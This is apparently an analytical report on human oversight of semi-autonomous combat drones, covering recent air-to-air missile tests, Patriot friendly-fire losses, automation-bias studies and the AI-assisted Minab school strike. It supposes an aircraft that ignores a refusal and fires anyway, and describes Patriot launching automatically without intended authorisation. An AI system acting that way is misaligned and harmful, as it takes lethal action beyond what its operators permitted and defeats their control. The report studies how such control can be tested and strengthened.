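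The Pentagon's directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, so these aircraft can enter service without it as long as the Air Force keeps them semi-autonomous, as it described them in 2026. A future mode that lets the aircraft pick their own targets within an area would require the review but would not break the directive. The Air Force's own promise rules out such a mode, and the service could withdraw that promise more easily than the Pentagon could change a directive.

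The directive also affects Jensen's hope of overnight updates. Once a system has passed its operational tests, further changes require new testing to confirm that the important safety features still work. Engineers can automate much of this testing, and could plausibly check overnight that a new version still waits for permission. Checking that it hasn't become worse at telling a fighter from an airliner would probably take longer.

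### Cockpit, command aircraft or ground

The directive leaves open where the operator should sit. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a trade-off: a pilot close to the fight can react quickly when it changes, while a command centre can see the whole campaign and put aircraft where they will do most good.

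The analysts illustrate this with F-35s and uncrewed aircraft on a mission to find enemy fighters. A command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away. If it can control the uncrewed aircraft separately, it can send them to help while the F-35s continue their mission at greater risk. A pilot who could refuse to release the uncrewed aircraft might save the formation but lose the valuable aircraft.

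A large command aircraft is a possible compromise. Its crew could use radar to watch a wide area while staying some distance behind the fighters. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres can communicate by direct radio over roughly 800 kilometres before the curve of the earth blocks the signal. A ground station with a short mast can reach an aircraft at that height over only about half that distance.

| | Fighter cockpit | Command aircraft | Ground |
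|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The pilot also has to fly and survive | A crew can divide the work | Commanders can add people and change shifts |
| Delay | Negligible over a direct link | Negligible over a direct link | About half a second for an order and reply through a high satellite, plus processing |
| Jamming | A short link is hardest to block, but transmitting may reveal the fighter | The link is longer and easier to jam | Usually needs satellites or relays, which an enemy may jam or attack |
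| Knowledge of the fight | Best view of what is happening nearby | Wide radar picture | Most records and specialist advice, but only the local detail that the links carry |
| Physical risk | Highest | Lower, though the aircraft is a valuable target | Lowest, though an enemy can strike bases |

Delay matters less than it did for the Reaper because nobody is steering the aircraft. Two aircraft that start 60 kilometres apart and fly towards each other, each at 1,000 kilometres an hour, will meet in under two minutes. Understanding the situation takes a director much more of that time than a half-second delay does. A director on the ground may need longer because the aircraft has to send them what a pilot can already see.

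Jamming is a more serious problem for distant directors. Other things being equal, a radio signal is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance, so a jammer needs much less power to drown it out. CSIS's scenarios assume that both sides can still support air operations from space. That assumption is optimistic for directing the aircraft by satellite from a command centre, because a strong opponent would try hard to disrupt that support.

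CSIS concludes that pilots should control the uncrewed aircraft when tactics have to change quickly, and that command centres should control them when the main task is to concentrate force. This seems right, but it needs a clear handover, as would Brontanax, which also has two possible commanders. If the command centre takes an aircraft away from a pilot who was counting on its missiles, the pilot has to know before the enemy arrives.

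### Fighter pilots or other directors

The best argument for having fighter pilots direct uncrewed aircraft, as for keeping a pilot in Tempest, is that they can still direct nearby aircraft after the link to the ground fails. An aircraft that is not allowed to choose new targets for itself could then get them from a pilot 50 kilometres away. Pilots also know from experience how an opponent is likely to react to a missile and how long a friendly aircraft can safely wait. They have a strong reason to watch the uncrewed aircraft closely, since those aircraft may be their only protection from the enemy.

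Air & Space Forces Magazine also argues that crewed formations work because decades of experience have fitted their procedures to the way people behave, while engineers on the new aircraft have concentrated on taking the person out of the machine. It therefore recommends that combat pilots help decide how the aircraft should interact with people. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow that combat pilots have to direct every aircraft, since they can help design a system that other people use.

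The main objection to directing uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit is the pilot's workload. Earlier experiments suggest that a pilot in danger will neglect the other aircraft, and an F-22 has no second crew member to take over. Jensen acknowledged that managing other aircraft is currently a high mental burden, though he expects better autonomy to reduce it. Another objection is that if an enemy shoots down a pilot who is directing four uncrewed aircraft, all four lose their director.

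Directing these aircraft consists of setting tasks, following several aircraft on a map and deciding what to attack. The case for directors who are not fighter pilots is that this work doesn't require the reflexes or physical fitness needed to fly a fighter, and that fighter pilots take years to train. The Air Force already has air battle managers, officers who direct fighters from radar aircraft and ground stations but are not pilots. They are used to following many aircraft at once, which is closer to the new job than flying one aircraft very well. They have less practice working with aircraft that have no pilot to question a bad order.

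Another advantage of directing the aircraft from the ground is endurance. Jensen pointed out that the director of an autonomous aircraft needs rest and food, though the aircraft does not. Ground crews can hand over to a fresh shift, as Reaper crews did several times a day. A fighter pilot eventually has to fly home, and if the uncrewed aircraft stays, someone else must take over directing it.

Any arrangement will need some people on the ground. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) explains that the uncrewed aircraft may take off from different bases and join the fighters in the air, so somebody has to supervise them until then. The division that suits Brontanax would work here too, with fighter pilots taking over from people on the ground or in a command aircraft for combat against other aircraft. The Air Force would have to train both groups on the same controls.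 It also couldn't solve its staffing problem just by giving its existing fighter pilots a tablet.

### Selecting and training the first operators

The people now learning to operate the aircraft come from both sides of this argument. The Experimental Operations Unit began with Jensen, who had flown the MQ-9 Reaper, and an F-35 pilot. Both had worked in operational testing and taught at the Air Force's weapons school, which trains its best tacticians. Their selection suggests that the Air Force valued tactical skill and experience of remote operations more than a particular pilot qualification. But two outstanding officers are poor evidence of how well a typical operator would perform after standard training.

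The unit treats the mission autonomy software much like a student pilot. The software first has to stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before instructors give it harder tasks. Epperson said in February 2026 that the service was still learning what training people would need as the software changed. Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, reports that Jensen's team was considering "autonomous fighter squadrons" and working out which jobs existing specialists could do and which might need new training courses.

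According to Cantwell, pilots at first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less as they gained confidence, especially in simulators. This makes it more realistic for one pilot to direct several aircraft. The change could also be an early sign of automation bias, so designers should be careful about removing information merely because experienced pilots no longer ask for it.

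Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be the key to building trust (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). They are just as useful for teaching distrust if instructors plant mistakes for the operator to catch. Jensen also wants the aircraft to explain their actions after a flight in language pilots use, because an engineer's analysis of the data would be too slow and technical for a squadron. An operator who learns why an aircraft turned the wrong way can better predict when it will do so again.

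The same simulators could help settle who should direct the aircraft. The Air Force could give fighter pilots, Reaper pilots and air battle managers the same training and missions, first with good links and then with jamming, and count the aircraft each group lost and the wrong targets it approved. Each group should work from both a simulated cockpit and a ground station. Otherwise, if air battle managers on the ground did better than fighter pilots in the cockpit, it would be hard to tell whether their background or their location made the difference.

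## Missile tests by uncrewed fighters and who authorised the shots

Turkey, Australia and the United States have fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jet fighters since November 2025. In the Australian test, an operator aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot. It is much less clear who authorised the shots in the other two. The tests showed that the aircraft could launch a missile, but they show little about how well a person can judge which targets to attack.

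| | Ghost Bat (Australia) | Kizilelma (Turkey) | YFQ-42A (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 December 2025 | 29 November 2025 | November 2026 |
| Place | Woomera, South Australia | Off Sinop, in the Black Sea | China Lake, California |
| Missile | AIM-120 | Gökdoğan | AIM-120 |
| Target | Phoenix jet drone | Jet-powered drone | A "digital target" |
| Other aircraft | E-7A Wedgetail and F/A-18F Super Hornet | Five F-16s and an Akıncı drone | None named |
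| Result | Target destroyed | Target destroyed | Missile launched |

Both types of missile can hit aircraft too far away for a pilot to see.

### How the Ghost Bat shot down its target

The Ghost Bat carried one AIM-120 missile under its body. Two crewed aircraft also took part, a two-seat Super Hornet fighter and a Wedgetail. The Wedgetail is a converted airliner with a large radar and a cabin of operators who direct other aircraft.

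The most detailed account comes from Boeing (2025), the Ghost Bat's manufacturer. The three aircraft took off from separate places, and once they were airborne an operator in the Wedgetail took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, which meant looking after its safety and overseeing the attack. The Ghost Bat joined the Super Hornet in formation. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the Wedgetail and fired.

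Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, head of the Royal Australian Air Force, described much the same sequence to reporters, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. He said the custodian gave the Ghost Bat the authority to "deploy, engage, and fire" after the target was handed over to the Wedgetail. The custodian therefore held weapon release authority, but was not aboard the aircraft that fired or the one that identified the target. Neither account includes the custodian's rank, or whether a more senior officer or the range's safety staff also had to agree.

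Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that neither Boeing nor the Australian military had said whether the Ghost Bat could find and track the target alone. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* found no infrared sensor in photographs of the trial, though the aircraft's nose could have held a radar. The Ghost Bat may not have needed either sensor, since The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) reports that the targeting data came from the Super Hornet.

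Sharing data among three aircraft does not verify it. If the Super Hornet's crew had mistaken a friendly jet for the target, the same mistake could have appeared on the custodian's screen and in the Ghost Bat's software. The Wedgetail's own radar could have given the custodian an independent check, but neither Boeing nor Chappell says whether it did.

Before it had permission to fire, the Ghost Bat flew in formation and moved into position. Boeing credits its mission autonomy software in general terms but does not say whether the software chose the position or the custodian ordered the move. Chappell described the custodian's authority as covering deploying as well as firing, which suggests that the custodian had some say in the move. The aircraft launched the missile after permission was given, but it is unclear whether it fired at once or timed the shot itself, and whether the custodian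 could still have cancelled the attack. An AIM-120 homes in with its own radar at the end of its flight, so nobody has to guide it all the way, whereas a Reaper's sensor operator guides a Hellfire to its target.

Having no pilot also changed the work on the ground. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the missile, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit.

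The Wedgetail served as the kind of command aircraft that American planners have considered. Its custodian directed only one uncrewed aircraft against one target. A Wedgetail had already controlled two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one, according to a Boeing executive quoted by The War Zone. Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for each crewed combat aircraft. At that ratio, four fighters would fly with at least 12 uncrewed aircraft, compared with the one that the custodian directed at Woomera.

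### "Detect, decide, and strike"

A short summary on a Royal Australian Air Force website, presumably about this test, concludes that a semi-autonomous aircraft can "detect, decide, and strike at range". Only "strike at range" clearly fits the Ghost Bat. In Boeing's account of the sequence, the Super Hornet identified the target and the custodian decided to attack it. The full phrase fairly describes the three aircraft and their crews working together.

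The summary also says that uncrewed systems can "execute lethal decisions" within a controlled network. This is compatible with the official account, because a machine can execute a person's decision, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the aircraft made the decision.

Other descriptions make the human role less clear. Boeing called the test an "autonomous weapon engagement", and Army Recognition wrote that the Ghost Bat had "autonomously launched" its missile in an attack supervised from the Wedgetail. Supervision could mean that the custodian was only on the loop, but Boeing said that the aircraft received authorisation, which puts the custodian in the loop.

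Boeing and Chappell were both directly involved, and both say permission was given before the shot, so their accounts are the better evidence. Under the Pentagon's directive, such an attack would be semi-autonomous because people selected the target.

### Kizilelma's radar and its unknown authoriser

Turkey had fired first, nine days earlier, from the fifth prototype of Kizilelma, an uncrewed fighter built by the Turkish drone manufacturer Baykar. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, adds that the prototype launched two missiles, one of them at a physical target, though he dates the test to December.

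Kizilelma did more of the sensing itself than the Ghost Bat apparently did. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* reports that the aircraft's Murad radar detected the target, and Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) also credits the radar. It was initially unclear whether the radar or the electro-optical sensor had found the target, according to The War Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*. European Security & Defence (2025) reports that the radar also supplied the firing solution (the data needed to aim the missile). The target data therefore did not have to come from another aircraft.

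It is not publicly clear who authorised the shot, where that person sat, or what Kizilelma did by itself before and after receiving permission. Five F-16s flew in formation with it to demonstrate crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, according to C4ISRNET (2025), but their pilots did not necessarily give it orders. The Akıncı, another Baykar drone, was there to record the test. Crews in ground stations operate Baykar's other armed drones, so an operator on the ground seems most likely to have authorised the shot, but this is an inference.

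Knowing who authorised the shot matters more when the aircraft can find its own targets. A Ghost Bat that relies on a Super Hornet for targeting data cannot easily attack alone. Militarnyi's *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile* reports that Kizilelma had the radar, firing solution and missile on board, and that Baykar presents it as able to fight without crewed aircraft. Such an attack may need a person only to authorise it.

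### The YFQ-42A and its digital target

The US Air Force described missile tests by both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A as "live-fire", though each aircraft fired at a digital target. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A launched its AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, which helps the aircraft stay hidden from radar. That missile was live, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). The YFQ-44A had fired an inert AIM-120 in July, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

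DefenseScoop and Rogoway (2026), whose *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* quotes the Air Force's announcement, don't say who authorised the YFQ-42A's shot or where that person was. They also don't explain how the aircraft received target data, or what it did on its own before and after it was given permission to fire. The announcement says earlier flights with an inert missile had checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. Given the Air Force's promise about weapon release, a person presumably authorised the shot, but the public can't tell whether they were in a cockpit, a command aircraft or a ground station.

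According to Trevithick, Mark Shushnar of Anduril said that in the July test the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack, and the aircraft fired. This resembles the Australian sequence, in which a person ordered the attack and the aircraft carried it out. But Shushnar did not say where the operator was or what produced the track. General Atomics may have arranged its test differently.

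### What a successful shot proves

A successful test shows that every step worked at least once. Target data reached the right aircraft, permission arrived, and the missile left cleanly. The Ghost Bat and Kizilelma also destroyed real aircraft, while the YFQ-42A's target was digital. These are real achievements, especially for the Australian team, which went from idea to shot in nine months.

However, one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing a single test. Even ten successes in ten attempts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 74% of the time.

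These successes are also weak evidence that the aircraft would obey a refusal. An aircraft that ignored the permission step and fired as soon as it was in position could have produced the same hit. To rule this out, testers have to refuse a valid target, leave a request unanswered, cut the link, and cancel an approval just before launch. They should also approve one target and then switch the data to another, to see whether the approval wrongly carries over. These tests don't require a real missile, and the developers may well have run them in private. The U.S. Air Force says it checked in simulation that the YFQ-44A carried out operators' commands precisely, but it has not said whether those commands included refusals.

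The custodian who authorised the shot at Woomera had an even easier task than the aircraft. The range was cleared, and everyone involved knew the planned target was a drone launched to be shot down. Refusing would have spoiled the demonstration, which the government announced along with about A$1.4 billion of investment (Australian Department of Defence, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025). Approval under those conditions is almost no evidence of how the same person would treat a doubtful target.

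In a war, the radar contact might be an off-course airliner or a friendly fighter with a broken identification transponder. A demonstration with one known target and one expected approval does not test whether the operator would notice that the contact was not an enemy, let alone under jamming, with civilians nearby or with several requests waiting.

### A test of human judgement

Digital targets are much more useful for testing people than for testing missiles, because they can include airliners, which would be too dangerous to use in a live test. A good trial would put trained operators at the equipment they would use in war and show them valid and invalid targets without saying which were which.

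The targets should be invalid for different reasons. In some cases the software would have misidentified the aircraft. In others it would have identified the type correctly, but the aircraft would have crossed a border that the rules of engagement forbid attacking across, or the situation would have changed since the software sent its request. Operators who only check whether the label matches the picture would catch the misidentifications but miss the other problems.

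Testers would then vary the time allowed, from perhaps ten seconds to several minutes. They would send some requests singly and others in groups of three, and degrade some of the pictures as jamming would. For each request, they would record whether the operator approved, refused, asked for more information or ran out of time. Operators should give their reasons before they learn whether they were right, because an operator who refuses correctly for a bad reason may not refuse correctly the next time.

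Suppose the software sends 100 requests, of which 80 are valid. The results might look like this:

| | Valid targets approved (of 80) | Wrong targets approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Operator with ten seconds | 80 | 18 | 82 |
| Operator with two minutes | 76 | 2 | 94 |

The operator with ten seconds is right 82% of the time but stops only two of the 20 wrong attacks, which is barely better than having no operator. The operator with two minutes stops 18 but also refuses four valid targets. Recording both kinds of mistake matters because an operator who refused every target would never approve a wrong one but would be useless in a war.

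Twenty wrong targets would be too few to draw a firm conclusion. If operators approved none of 60 wrong targets, testers could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would require operators to reject about 300 wrong targets without a mistake. That many trials would be impractical with live missiles but manageable in a simulator with a group of operators.

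The proportion of wrong targets also matters, because people who know that one request in five has a wrong target will look for them. In service, a wrong target may come up only once in several shifts, so part of the trial should hide a few in long, dull shifts to test for automation bias.

Operators may refuse to authorise a shot more readily in a simulator than in combat, because a simulator can't reproduce the fear of losing friends if a valid target escapes. Exercises with real aircraft and crews could add some of that pressure, but they would work only if commanders treated a well-founded refusal as a success, even when it spoiled the planned attack.

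The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss its test plans for the Emerald Flag exercise beforehand and would release only "limited details" afterwards. The number of attacks that operators refused, and their reasons, would be among the most useful details to release.

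## Human approval under time pressure in the Patriot and Maven cases

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground, and the Maven Smart System is software that helps American commanders find and select targets. Neither is an aircraft, but both show what can happen when people have to judge a machine's proposal quickly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. In February 2026, on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces using Maven hit a school and killed about 120 children.

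### How a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

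The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile, its failure to answer an electronic identification signal, and other characteristics. The classification rules had to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

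The battery queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Several safeguards should have prevented the shot.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply | The equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit |
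| An unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the airspace from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| A safe route home | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were |
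| A procedure for aircraft without working IFF | The Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed |
| The Patriot crew's own judgement | Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms |

The crew's two pieces of evidence, the symbol and the missing IFF reply, were not independent, because the computer had used the missing reply to choose the symbol. Checking IFF again therefore could not have exposed the mistake. The unencrypted code could have exposed it, if the Tornado's equipment could still send that code. Someone at headquarters who knew that friendly aircraft were returning could also have caught it.

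It is hard to blame the Patriot crew for firing, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them while they waited for more information. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both changes would give Patriot crews more reliable information, which is more realistic than expecting them to make better judgements in the same amount of time.

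### The loss of a US Navy F/A-18

Patriot has two modes. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. The ministry's summary does not identify which mode was in use when the Tornado was lost, though it describes a crew deciding to fire.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

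On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported.

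Commanders had added a human decision, but the officer who made it did not know or had forgotten that it would fire a missile. The same confusion could arise with an armed aircraft if one command both prepared a weapon and permitted its use. These two steps need separate commands, and the operator's screen has to show what the aircraft will do after each one.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the attack after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The US Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented a third mistake, but it would have left too little time to stop many ballistic missiles. In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

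### Boredom, panic and rote drills

Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are harder to interpret. Its software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Operators also had few ways to influence an automatic attack once it had begun.

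Patriot's automatic mode seemed to work well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army became overconfident, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

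After the 2003 losses, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that the Army could not expect them to. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. When it does happen, they must first spend much of the minute working out what is going on.

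Training made this worse because crews practised set drills and qualified by completing them correctly, which gave them little practice at deciding that the computer was wrong. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone sits at the controls. The Army also trusted Patriot more than its record justified. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements in the 2003 war were against friendly aircraft.

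The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

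Hawley would keep automatic fire because people approving each shot may be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once. He would let crews build trust gradually through experience, train them on difficult cases, and test new designs with users while engineers can still make changes.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes by having them answer a question, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and seeing whether they change their answer. Two accidents cannot show how often people accept such mistakes.

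Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was said to have been extensively tested and whether its advice was right.

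People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then see its limits as they learn more. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

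For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had been to university. On the easier questions, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

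Those percentages are low, but they include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. For the cases in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public an 18.2% chance. Even at the cadets' lower rate, a force could expect to approve about eight of every 100 wrong targets its software proposed. This is only a rough guide, because real decisions would differ from a survey question.

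Both groups rejected good advice in about 45% of trials, so the cadets were no better at using it. The same person can show both automation bias and excessive distrust, and training against one may not fix the other. Distrust can also be fatal, as when the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

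The cadets' training may explain their better result, but the experiment does not prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right compared with the public's 52%, although the analysis accounted for this. The public also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

Professionals make such mistakes in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with AI advice. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more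 on the AI.

Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many of the experiments that found it used online workers, who had little reason to check the answers carefully. Experiments in which experts did their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. However, higher stakes do not necessarily make people less deferential. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found a tendency for people to defer more to incorrect AI when more depended on the decision, even though they took longer over it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people making simulated decisions about whether to kill reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them at random.

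People may also fail to notice their own bias. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted its morals. These accounts show what participants thought of the advice, but they are weak evidence of how it affected them.

### What helped people resist wrong advice

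More time to decide sometimes helps. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, describes an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong AI prediction. It also describes a finding that people with more time accepted AI recommendations more often. Extra time is therefore most useful if the person has something to check.

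Adding an explanation to the AI's answer is a less reliable remedy. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66% of the time, and lay people about 76%. People who were also given reasons or shown the relevant text highlighted still made more errors than people who had no AI advice. An explanation from the same system may make a wrong answer more convincing.

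Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. They also cite a review in which people made more of these errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Planting wrong targets would give operators a reason to keep checking without making the software worse, and would also be useful for testing them.

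In the pathology experiment, people with more experience and more confidence in their own judgement relied less on the AI. This supports Hawley's argument for longer training on hard cases. It also suggests a problem for an air force that recruits mission operators quickly in a crisis, because these operators will have had the least time to develop that confidence.

Operators could be asked to judge a target before they see the software's recommendation, but the evidence for this safeguard is mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's advice came first. The faster method is probably better for an incoming missile, but an extra minute matters much less when the target is a building, so an independent first judgement is worth trying there.

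### Maven and 1,000 targets in a day

Maven, which Palantir supplies, combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an Army unit using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

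The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that people have very little time to review targets at this pace, so mistakes are inevitable.

Striking 1,000 targets in a day means an average of one roughly every 86 seconds across the whole campaign. Each approval could have taken longer than that if several teams worked in parallel. With 50 teams, for example, each team would have 72 minutes per target.

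Some of the work also took place before the war. According to Newser's summary of press reports, the Minab school was already on an American target list, and people familiar with the operation said it had been categorised as a factory and approved. A planner may have spent hours on such a target months earlier. Someone still had to decide to strike it on the day, and the published figures do not show how long that decision took.

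The time available to check each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers. Twenty people working one eight-hour shift could check 1,000 targets if one person spent just under ten minutes on each. Spending an hour on each would take 125 people, still far fewer than the old cell needed. Commanders and lawyers are harder to add than analysts, but an armed force that saves so much labour with software could assign some of the freed staff to checking.

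### The Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, was one of the first day's targets. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

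The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been walled off since 2015 and later gained its own entrances, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then it also had bright paint and playgrounds. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a legitimate military target, according to the legal website Just Security.

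Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets included alerts about old intelligence. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. American doctrine includes a process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional.

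O'Connor writes that several news organisations, citing US officials, also blamed over-reliance on AI. That claim is harder to assess. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, while Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Both accounts could be right, since software that relies on an old military label will reproduce the error of the people who failed to update it. If officials also dismissed automatic alerts, they trusted the software's list of targets while ignoring its warnings about the data.

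A person may well have approved the strike without noticing anything wrong. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have been able to see the information needed to refuse.

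AI's role in the strike remains unresolved because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, as EconoTimes noted in October. In March a preliminary investigation found that American forces were probably responsible and that the target data was out of date. The Pentagon announced a separate investigation the same month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN reported, in a story carried by the broadcaster KEYT, that by early July nobody had ordered a further review of all the intelligence, which would normally follow such an incident almost at once. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

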